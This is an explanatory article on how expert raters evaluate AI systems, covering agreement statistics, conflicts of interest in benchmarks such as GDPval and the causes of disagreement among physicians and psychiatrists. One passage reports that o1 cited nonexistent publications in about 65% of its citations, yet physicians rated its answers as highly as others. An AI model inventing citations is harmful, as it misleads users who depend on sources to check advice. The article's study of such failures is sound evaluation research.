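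The last of these studies compared only 18 pairs of notes, and its human notes came from ordinary practice. Busy clinicians may write worse notes than volunteers who can concentrate on a recording, which may account for part of the AI's advantage. That would not explain Suki's result, because its specialists also worked from recordings. Differences in sound quality or in the tools may explain more. None of the three comparisons shows how good a note is after a clinician has corrected the AI's draft, which is how hospitals are supposed to use these tools.

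### Independent grading, discussion and the Delphi method

Experts who grade separately can correct one another's mistakes. Suppose three accountants each judge a report correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. If two of them follow the most senior, all three will agree but be right only 80% of the time. Independent grading also leaves a record of dissent that organisers can examine later.

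Its drawback is that two experts can outvote a third who has noticed something they missed, such as the foreign tax hidden in the tour report. Discussion after grading gives her a chance to explain. The organisers should save everyone's first grade, which shows how far the experts agreed on their own, and then collect revised grades that draw on the discussion. However, people may change their grades because a colleague is confident or important. Discussion is also better at correcting oversights than at resolving differences in values. Two accountants who disagree about whether layout matters may settle on a middle score that neither believes in.

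The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is designed to let experts exchange reasons with less social pressure. Experts answer a question separately and give their reasons. An organiser sends everyone a summary without names, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or meet a rule for agreement that the organiser set in advance.

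Suppose five accountants estimate how many hours it would take to correct the tour report, and answer 2, 2, 3, 4 and 20, for a median of 3. The one who said 20 explains anonymously that the report lacks tax certificates from three countries. The others check the files and see that she is right. The second-round answers are 3, 12, 15, 16 and 20, so her explanation has raised the median to 15.

The same process can also suppress dissent. If the summary had given only the median, the accountant who said 20 might have lowered her answer to 5 just to be closer to the rest. Organisers can reduce this risk by circulating reasons as well as numbers, asking people why they changed their minds, and publishing the disagreements that remain. They should not count five matching answers in the last round as five independent opinions, because everyone has read the same summary by then.

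The Delphi method suits a few important questions better than routine grading. A panel could use it to decide how many points a rubric should give for showing foreign tax. Running several Delphi rounds on each of GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per system would take far too long.

### Pay and conflicts of interest

Experts are usually paid, often by an organisation with a stake in the result. OpenAI paid the GDPval experts who judged its own models. Patwardhan and colleagues report rates of at least $40 an hour, regardless of how the models performed. They occasionally offered bonuses for completing more work, subject to quality checks. The checks mattered because such bonuses could encourage a grader to skim a long spreadsheet.

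Flat pay and blinding make it hard for graders to favour the company paying them, and in this case a competitor's system came first. But the company still chose the occupations, prepared the systems and decided what to publish, and blinding the graders doesn't prevent bias in those choices. An outside group could check them by running the same systems on the same tasks with graders it recruited.

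The scribe studies had different sponsors. Palm and colleagues, who reported favourable results, were all affiliated with Suki AI, whose product they were testing. Their result may still be right, but a hospital should want someone else to repeat the study. The VHA, as a health care provider, had less reason to favour the products, but The Hospitalist reports that its contracts kept the researchers from interpreting results for particular vendors. Readers therefore know that the 11 tools did badly on average, but not whether any one of them did well.

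Task writers can have conflicts of interest too. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released a test called GDPx, which it hoped would replace GDPval with longer, more realistic work. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12%. The start-ups plausibly know which tasks are hard for current systems, but they could also gain from low scores, which may persuade AI companies to buy more data. Independent professionals could check that the tasks are fair and typical of the job.

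### A panel to verify AGI

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were due to last until AGI arrived. Under the new agreement, its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

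Both companies therefore had a financial interest in the verdict. OpenAI could also choose when to make the declaration that would trigger the panel's review. For the panel to be independent in practice, the companies would have needed to agree before any declaration on its members, their pay, the evidence they would see and the number of votes required. The members would also have needed a more exact definition. A high GDPval score, for example, could not have settled the matter, because the test covers only computer-based tasks and much valuable work is physical.

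The panel probably has little left to decide. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, under which Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and runs through 2032. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. The terms he quotes do not expressly abolish the panel.

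## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters grading separately reach the same verdict. If two accountants review the same 100 tour reports and give the same verdict on 80, their agreement is 80%.

That figure can mean very little. Suppose two other accountants have heard that most reports are fine, so each passes 90 of the 100 at random without opening any. They will both pass about 81 reports and both fail about one, so they will agree on about 82%, which is more than the two accountants who read every report.

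Early studies measured agreement as the raw percentage of cases on which raters agreed, as Banerjee et al. recount in *Beyond kappa* (1999). In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, Cohen's kappa, which is still widely used.

### Cohen's kappa

Kappa compares the agreement that two raters reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

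The numerator is the raters' agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest value that difference could take. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number.

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. If both accountants pass 80% of reports, they would both pass a report by chance 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, for a total of 68%. If both pass 50%, the total is 25% + 25% = 50%. The table shows two pairs of accountants with very different kappas, although each pair agrees on 80 of 100 reports.

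| | Both pass 80% of reports | Both pass 50% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that both pass | 70 | 40 |
| Reports that both fail | 10 | 40 |
| Reports on which they differ | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. In the left-hand column, each accountant fails 20 reports, and the other agrees on only half of them. In the right-hand column, each fails 50, and the other agrees on 40. A client therefore has much more reason to trust a "fail" from the second pair.

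But the first pair may be just as skilled despite their lower kappa, because kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad reports. If two accountants each have a 90% chance of judging any report correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of reports whatever the mix. Their kappa will be 0.64 if half the reports deserve to pass, but 0.39 if nine in ten do. Comparing kappas across datasets is therefore risky. A team that tests its rubric on mostly good reports may get a lower kappa than a team with a worse rubric and a more even mix. Publishing the full table of verdicts lets readers check for this.

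Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad, which is too strict for ordered categories. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives an example in which two neurologists each sorted the records of 149 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for only 64 patients, or 43%, which gives a kappa of 0.21. But many of their disagreements were between neighbouring classes, such as "certain" and "probable". If these count as agreement, the neurologists agreed on 128 patients, or 86%. Chance agreement also rises, from 28% to 65%, and kappa comes to 0.60.

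Weighted kappa makes this kind of allowance by giving partial credit when ratings are close but not identical. Researchers should set the amount of credit before they see the ratings, because the allowance nearly tripled the neurologists' kappa without either of them changing a diagnosis.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who judge the same items. Many evaluations have more raters than that, and few raters have time to judge everything. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, handles any number of raters, copes with missing ratings, and can be set up for unordered categories, ordered categories or numerical scores. It starts from disagreement:

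alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose three accountants score tour reports from 1 to 5, and each scores only two of the three reports. The first report gets scores of 5 and 4, the second gets 3 and 3, and the third gets 1 and 2. Each pair of accountants has only one report in common, which is too few for Cohen's kappa to be useful.

For numerical scores, alpha measures disagreement by the squared difference between two scores. The squared differences between the two scores for each of the three reports are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. To find the disagreement expected by chance, we pair each of the six scores with every other, regardless of which report it came from. The average squared difference across these pairs is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83.

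If we had treated the scores as unordered labels, like the names of colours, a 5 and a 4 would count as a complete disagreement. The accountants would have disagreed on two reports out of three, and 14 of the 15 possible pairs of scores would differ, so alpha would be only 0.29. A published alpha is hard to interpret unless the researchers specify which version they used. Three reports are far too few for a real study, because changing one score could change alpha a lot.

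Alpha corrects for chance, so, like kappa, it is sensitive to the mix of items. If almost every report gets a 4, the disagreement expected by chance is tiny, and a few stray scores can lower alpha sharply.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, which Li and colleagues used for their students' scores, suits numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, as opposed to differences between the raters. Variance, the usual measure of spread, makes this precise. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, give formulas that reduce to this one when the result is the average of *k* raters:

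intraclass correlation = item variance / (item variance + rater variance / *k*)

Here "rater variance" covers everything the raters add, including general harshness, personal reactions to particular items and plain slips.

Suppose the quality of tour reports has a variance of 100, and rater error adds another 100 to the variance of the scores. One accountant's scores then have an intraclass correlation of 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. If four accountants score every report and the organisers average their scores, the figure rises to 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. It rises because one accountant may score a report too high and another too low, and these errors partly cancel in the average, while the real differences between reports remain. Averaging does not remove errors that raters share, like the one over the pump manual.

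In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (Kara and Işık, 2026), three neurosurgeons, blinded to the source, scored 90 chatbot answers to questions that patients ask after back surgery. For accuracy, the intraclass correlation was 0.250 for a single surgeon and 0.500 for the average of all three. For overall quality, it was 0.524 and 0.768, respectively.

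The right version of the intraclass correlation depends on how organisers will use the scores. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise using the single-rater figure if one rater will do the eventual scoring, even if the reliability study had several. In *Better Together*, where raters applied a rubric to intelligence reports, the intraclass correlation was 0.498 for the averages of two raters and 0.897 for the averages of 15. The two-rater figure implies about 0.33 for a single rater, so an agency that hired one rater per report would get much less reliable scores than the 0.897 suggests.

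The same caution applies to the 0.957 that Li and colleagues found for their panel of 12 students on the 0–5 scale. That figure is probably the reliability of the panel's average rating, in which case the reliability of a single student's rating would be about 0.65.

Researchers must also decide whether a rater's general harshness counts as error. If one accountant always scores reports ten points below another, their scores are perfectly consistent but do not agree, and an ordinary correlation would not show the gap. Consistency is enough when every accountant scores every report and the organisers want only a ranking, because the harsh accountant lowers all the scores equally. Organisers need absolute agreement when reports have to reach a pass mark or when different accountants score different reports.

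Like kappa and alpha, the intraclass correlation falls when the items are very similar. In Kara and Işık's study, 76.7% of the accuracy ratings were the top score, 4 out of 4, and no answer averaged below 3. With so little difference between answers, even small disagreements made up most of the variation. The low correlation of 0.250 means that a single surgeon's accuracy scores did not separate better answers from worse ones well, not that the surgeons often disagreed about whether an answer was right.

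Combining very different items has the opposite effect. In the study by Li and colleagues, the language models had an intraclass correlation of 0.944 across all the benchmarks but only 0.573 on summaries. The overall figure was high largely because some of the other benchmarks had clear-cut answers, so it would mislead anyone planning to use those models to grade summaries.

Cohen's kappa is usually enough for two raters who sort items into categories. Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient when there are several raters, missing ratings or ordered categories. The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, especially when the final result is a panel's average. Its standard formulas assume that every rater scores every item, but ten Hove and colleagues extend it to designs where some raters score only some of the items.

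### GDPval's agreement figure

OpenAI used a simpler measure for the experts who graded GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI system's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, so two identical verdicts count as 1, a win and a tie as 0.5, and a win and a loss as 0. The average over pairs of graders who had judged the same work was 70.8%.

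This is the source of the 71% agreement usually quoted for GDPval. Verdicts one step apart earn half credit, so the figure is not the share of comparisons on which two experts gave the same verdict. For example, experts could reach 70.8% by giving identical verdicts 60% of the time and verdicts one step apart 21.6% of the time.

The figure also includes agreement by chance. Two graders who each tossed a coin to call every comparison a win or a loss would score 50% on average. If they chose at random among win, tie and loss, they would score about 56%, because they get half credit when only one of them calls a tie. If both called everything a tie, they would score 100%.

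The experts' 70.8% agreement is therefore well above guessing. With 50% as the chance level, Cohen's formula gives (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. The true chance level depends on how often the graders chose each verdict. If they had preferred the human's work 70% of the time and never called a tie, chance agreement would be 58% and the formula would give about 0.30.

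Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha apply less directly to GDPval's scores because those scores are ordered. That is a fair objection to ordinary kappa, but weighted kappa and alpha both allow for order. GDPval's measure is the same as the observed agreement in one common form of weighted kappa, so it lacks only the correction for chance.

The correction would be particularly useful for comparing systems. Experts agreed most about the weaker systems, and the researchers think this is because those systems' work was easier to tell from the human's and less likely to win. Some of that extra agreement would arise by chance. If the human wins 90% of comparisons against a weak system, two graders who picked the human at that rate without reading anything would agree 82% of the time, the same as the accountants who passed 90% of their reports unread.

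### How high is high enough?

Researchers often attach a label to an agreement figure, and the most popular labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch. They called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Krippendorff was stricter about alpha, and suggested relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. For the intraclass correlation, Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.9 good and higher ones excellent.

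A value of 0.70 is "substantial", "moderate" or fit for tentative conclusions, depending on the statistic and the scheme used to interpret it. None of the boundaries is based on a calculation of the problems that lower agreement would cause. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the two neurologists.

The same ratings can also receive different labels. Four reviewers in *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations* assessed treatment guidelines for a disease of the blood vessels. The paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.73 for a single reviewer, labelled substantial, and 0.91 for the average of four, labelled almost perfect. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that the label for one dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, so researchers who want to promote a rating protocol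 could look for the most flattering one. Choosing the statistic before collecting the ratings prevents this.

Estimates of agreement are less certain in small studies. Koo and Li give an example of an intraclass correlation of 0.932 with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.879 to 0.965. They would call that reliability "good to excellent", although 0.932 alone would count as "excellent". They recommend using at least 30 varied items and three raters.

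A better standard would start from the consequences of a mistake. Moderate agreement may be enough to compare two systems over hundreds of reports, where many individual errors cancel out, but it is not enough when one accountant's verdict decides whether a client gets a refund of foreign tax.

### One rater over time

All these figures describe agreement between raters. Intra-rater reliability is the extent to which one rater gives the same verdict on the same item again. To measure it, organisers can mix some earlier reports into an accountant's pile a few weeks later, in a new order, and compare her two sets of verdicts. The gap should be long enough for her to forget what she decided. The same statistics apply, but Koo and Li recommend always using absolute agreement here, since a rater who scores everything ten points lower the second time has not repeated her original verdicts.

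An accountant can be consistent over time and still disagree with all her colleagues, perhaps because she always fails reports that hide the foreign tax. Measuring both kinds of reliability helps organisers decide what to fix. If two accountants agree on 82% of reports and each repeats her own verdicts only 82% of the time, careless slips could explain all their disagreement, and clearer instructions or more time might help. But if each repeats her own verdicts 98% of the time, they are probably applying different standards.

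## Why do qualified raters disagree?

An agreement figure shows how often two accountants differ over tour reports, but not why. One may be stricter than the other about everything (level noise). She may be no stricter in general but object to something in one particular report (pattern noise). Or she may have been tired that day and would judge the same report differently next week (occasion noise). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* takes these terms from *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. The three kinds of noise need different remedies. Organisers can adjust the scores of a rater who is always strict, but that doesn't correct for a rater who is tired.

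### Physicians grading health answers

The paper examines why the 186 physicians who checked AI answers for HealthBench disagreed. In each of 29,511 cases, physicians judged whether one answer met one criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. Because 94.1% of the cases had only two graders, almost every disagreement was one against one. Of all the marks, 77% were "met". Two physicians marking at random in that proportion would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians did better than chance but still disagreed often.

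Variance decomposition divides the variation in judgements among its sources. Suppose several accountants check tour reports against a list of criteria. If one accountant marks everything as met and another marks everything as not met, all the variation comes from the accountants. If they all mark "totals are correct" as met and "foreign tax is shown" as not met for every report, all the variation comes from the criteria. Usually the accountant and the criterion together don't fully predict the mark, and statisticians call the leftover variation the residual.

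Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the HealthBench marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The small share for physicians means that few were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven physicians whose grading stood out lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% residual includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model had no term for the individual case. For example, a good answer that both physicians passed and a bad one that both failed would add to the residual. When marks are 0 or 1, the variance between graders of the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree. Here that variance is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this estimate, disagreement over the same case makes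 up about 60% of all the variation, and real differences between cases judged on the same criterion make up a little over 20%.

The researchers also tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. The criterion being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method, so a few badly written criteria cannot be the main problem. Physicians disagreed somewhat more over criteria that called for a value judgement, but the wording and length of the text explained just 1.2% of the variation. None of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably from any other. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a model that used simple features, such as the length of the answer, identified the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Physicians disagreed most about middling answers and least about clearly good or bad ones, partly because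 the researchers used the same marks to measure both quality and disagreement.

Missing information was a more promising explanation for the disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversations behind 8,526 of the cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
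| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This makes sense. If a user asks whether a painkiller is safe without giving their age or other medicines, one physician may picture a healthy student and another an elderly patient with kidney disease. When the medical evidence is unsettled, both can agree that the answer should include that uncertainty.

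These labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with missing context and disagreed on many where no context was missing. But a factor that predicts individual cases poorly can still have a large effect on the total. If supplying the missing details cut the disagreement rate in those cases from 28.0% to 13.2%, disagreements across these 8,526 cases would fall by almost a third. That estimate assumes the missing details cause the disagreement, and conversations that lack them may differ in other ways too.

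Some of the remaining disagreement may be occasion noise, meaning that the same physician might grade the same case differently on another occasion. No physician graded the same case twice, so the researchers could not measure this. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are nearly as inconsistent when grading AI answers, much of their disagreement would be unpredictable even with a perfect description of each case.

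### Unclear labels

Instructions can also lack information. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether AI systems could propose astronomy questions that later research would take up. Raters read 90 questions alongside summaries of later papers and decided whether the papers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it independently without settling it, or not addressed it. Five of the seven raters were language models, and the other two were a human non-expert and a professional team of human annotators.

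The two human raters chose the same label less than half the time, for a kappa of 0.17. The models agreed with the professional team only slightly better, with kappas between 0.17 and 0.26. Mao blames the labels. A question counted as answered if later evidence "substantially" answered it, and raters could interpret that word very differently even with worked examples. Mao recommends fewer labels and conditions that raters can check. Mao's explanation is plausible, but some of the disagreement between the two human raters may come from their different knowledge of astronomy.

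Two experts can also understand the words and still judge different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists assess reviewers' criticisms of research papers. Two of them disagreed about a criticism of how a paper had calculated the power of a jet from a blazar, a type of very bright galaxy. The first rejected the criticism because the paper had used a different formula from the one the reviewer described. The second gave the reviewer credit for the broader worry that formulas for low-frequency measurements might not suit a high-frequency one. They had not settled whether to judge the detail or the larger point.

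### Standards that experts struggle to describe

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that organisers can prevent such splits just by asking experts to write down their standards. Nine experts scored AI-written business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's background and then adding the expert's account of how they scored.

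With the experts' descriptions of their criteria, the model matched seven of the nine experts less often, one equally often and only one more often. For one expert, exact matches fell from 32% to 18%. Accurate and complete descriptions should have helped. The experts may rely on experience that is hard to put into words, and because they described their criteria after scoring, some may have been rationalising. The model was also small and fairly old, and may have made poor use of the extra text.

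The model also matched the experts' scores 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% of the time on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that scores are easier to predict when the evidence is in the proposal. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model matched those scores 34% of the time even though judging market size usually takes outside knowledge.

The experts' scores also varied over time. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how often experts change their minds.

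### Psychiatrists and chatbots

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes going over the scales and practising together, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness, without knowing which model had written it. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, which is poor by the usual standards.

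In the paper's figures, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations, with scores an average of 0.602 points from their mean. Replies about suicidal thoughts were very slightly lower at 0.598, although the paper reports that suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement. Replies about ADHD caused the least, at 0.461. The gap is fairly small, but it is worrying that the experts agreed no better where a bad reply could be fatal.

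Unlike the HealthBench physicians, these psychiatrists differed in how strict they were overall. Psychiatrist A gave a reply a higher score than psychiatrist C did in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in only 15%. A five-point scale for empathy leaves more room for personal standards than a yes/no criterion, and one unusual rater matters far more in a group of three than in a group of 186.

The raters disagreed most about whether replies were clear about the chatbot's limits. C gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. Both had understood the instructions, but they wanted different things from a chatbot. In interviews, C explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

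Some of the psychiatrists' other disagreements seem to resemble those in HealthBench more closely. The third psychiatrist said the same reply might suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater might be imagining a different person. More context could reduce that problem, but it would not settle whether a chatbot must keep repeating that it is an AI.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) got much better agreement on a similar subject in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations for the safety of the chatbot's behaviour, with three clinicians per conversation. They trained beforehand, used a form with 30 specific items, and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 across all the psychiatrists' ratings.

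Training and a detailed form probably account for some of that difference. But the clinicians also saw whole conversations instead of single replies, and they all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so they may already have shared its standards. When they disagreed, the most common split was between the top rating, "Best Practice", and the bottom one, "High Potential for Harm". The scoring rule may have contributed, because the worst item on the form determined the rating. A clinician who thought the chatbot should have given a crisis number could move its score from the top to the bottom.

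The same raters can also agree more on some questions than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from AI systems. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far the AI soothed the user and 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem, but 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's position. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Still, a single agreement figure for a whole study could hide such differences.

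### Agreement on factual criteria

Raters can agree almost perfectly if the criteria are narrow enough. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a test of professional tasks that involve visual material such as blueprints, maps and X-rays. Three experts independently graded work on 50 of its tasks and agreed 99.8% of the time. About 70% of the marks were passes, so they would have agreed only 58% of the time by chance.

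The researchers attribute the 99.8% agreement to the criteria, which specify facts such as a correct value, an allowed margin of error or a required field. They used only the criteria with higher weights, so the figure may not apply to minor formatting checks. This agreement is very high even for factual questions. If the experts' mistakes were independent, each expert could have made only about one mistake per thousand judgements. An outside team should repeat the study before anyone treats 99.8% as normal.

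A factual criterion for the tour report might be "The foreign tax withheld comes to £4,310, to the nearest pound." Two accountants should rarely disagree about that. They could still disagree about whether the report explains the tax clearly, whether it should include a warning that the band's German dates lost money, or whether the client could use it without calling an accountant. If the criteria leave out those questions, a report gets no credit for handling them well.

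For each MKA task, one expert wrote the rubric, and a second expert in the same job reviewed the task for realism and accuracy. The rubrics contain 71 criteria on average, each weighted from 1 to 5. Another expert might have chosen different criteria or weights, but the agreement study did not test this. Its 99.8% agreement therefore shows only that experts could apply the rubrics consistently. When GDPval's experts instead judged which piece of work was better overall, their agreement score was 71%, even with half credit for near misses.

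### Error or information?

Many organisers treat disagreement as error. They assume that each item has a correct label, and that raters miss it because they are careless, badly trained or working from a vague rubric. The remedy is then to train the raters, rewrite the rubric and send the remaining disputes to adjudication. The clinicians' higher agreement (0.77, compared with the psychiatrists' 0.15) fits this view, but the two studies differed in too many ways to prove it.

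Other researchers think disagreement contains information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), reject the assumption that every item has a single true label. As *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* summarises their argument, people also disagree because the material is ambiguous, the guidelines are incomplete or the raters themselves differ. Lin and colleagues cite work by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), who found that majority voting can erase important differences between raters. Basile and colleagues (2021) argue that evaluations should represent disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. If five accountants pass one report by three votes to two and another unanimously, a majority vote records "pass" for both. Publishing the full counts would let readers distinguish an AI judge that makes a plain mistake from one that agrees with two of the five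 experts.

Disagreement caused by ambiguous instructions can reasonably be treated as error. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), an annotator applied criteria based on conversations with members of the communities concerned, but had not taken part in those conversations. The annotator thought one criterion forbade any embellishment, which its designer had not intended. If two of five annotators made this mistake, the resulting three-to-two split would not reflect different opinions about the image, because all five might see it the same way. The organisers should rewrite the criterion and collect the ratings again.

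Even here, where the criterion was badly worded, the organisers need to see the disagreement before they can correct the wording. A majority vote would have hidden the fault, and if three of the five raters had misread the criterion, the vote would have made their misreading the official result. Checking agreement separately for each criterion takes little work and helps find such faults.

The two psychiatrists' dispute over the chatbot's limits is harder to resolve. Organisers could rewrite the rubric so that a high score requires an explicit reminder that the chatbot is an AI. A and C would then give similar scores, but A might still think the reminder unnecessary, and the organisers would have settled the dispute in C's favour. Averaging the scores is no better, because a 4 from A and a 2 from C give a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

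Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help. They argue that agreement would require one expert to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that long calibration sessions could measure conformity instead of independent judgement. They recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and reporting ratings by approach. This is more honest than reporting an average, but someone still has to decide whether to include the reminder, and should explain that decision openly. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show whether a large part of the profession shares C's view or it is mostly C's own.

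Organisers often won't know in advance whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from different values, but discussion after grading can help them tell. An accountant who overlooked the foreign tax will probably change her verdict, but one who thinks the tax belongs in a footnote probably won't, and her dissent should stay on the record.

That record matters most when the dissenter may have noticed a danger. Bentley and colleagues used the majority rating as their reference, which overruled one of the three clinicians in 25% of their 450 ratings. Given how often one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm", some of the overruled clinicians had probably seen a serious risk where their colleagues saw none. A majority vote is a reasonable way to get one score for a chatbot, but a developer should still read the conversations the clinicians disagreed on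 before releasing it.

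## What makes ratings misleading even when raters agree?

If two accountants both approve a tour report because it is long and confidently written, there is no disagreement to alert the organisers that something needs attention. A bias that pushes every rater the same way can also raise kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation. To find it, organisers have to compare the ratings with something else, such as a fact check or ratings from a second group that worked under different conditions.

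### Long, fluent and confident answers

A rater who cannot check every claim in an answer may treat its length and polish as signs that the writer knew the subject. This guess, though reasonable when the writer is an accountant, is risky when the answer comes from a language model.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared how satisfied doctors were with each answer against the answer's citations, which anyone can check. The study had two stages and involved five physicians at an Israeli hospital. In the first stage, each physician questioned three AI systems (GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a product for medical questions) about five real treatment dilemmas and rated the final answers, knowing which system had written each one. In the second, the physicians submitted new dilemmas. Researchers put these to the same systems and also wrote their own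 answer to each one without AI. They gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style, and the physicians rated them without knowing the source.

The physicians' median satisfaction with the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages. About 65% of o1's citations referred to publications that did not exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Among the AI citations that did exist, the share relevant to the case fell from 99% in the first stage to 86% in the second, but satisfaction did not fall. When asked directly whether the answer was reliable for complex medical questions, the physicians also gave a median rating of 4 in both stages.

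Blinding could still make a difference. The dilemmas and the person questioning the AI both changed between the stages, and either change could have hidden an effect of knowing the source. The study was also small. By the researchers' calculation, it could reliably detect a difference of about half a point if scores had a standard deviation of one point. In the blinded stage, the physicians did rate the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall scores did not differ significantly.

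Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not assess whether the medical advice was correct, so MedINT went beyond the evidence when it announced in a press release, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), that satisfaction "did not correlate with factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness". MedINT's clinical team worked on the study, and the company sells tools for checking sources. An answer with an invented citation can still give good advice, but a physician cannot use the citation to confirm it.

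The best remedy is to separate checking from rating. In this study, a researcher who did not know the physicians' scores looked up the citations, and when two researchers independently judged the relevance of a sample of them, their kappa was 0.91. But checking the 1,755 citations in 175 answers takes a lot of work, and it will not catch a wrong dose that has no citation.

### The order of the answers

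Raters may favour whichever answer they read first. They may also compare each report with the ones before it, so a mediocre report looks good after three bad ones. If all raters see the items in the same order, they may all make the same mistake.

Suppose careful readers would prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons, but one time in five a rater just picks the first answer. If A always comes first, it wins 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68% of comparisons. If A always comes second, it wins 48% and looks like the weaker system. Shuffling the positions gives A 58%, which correctly ranks it above B but makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

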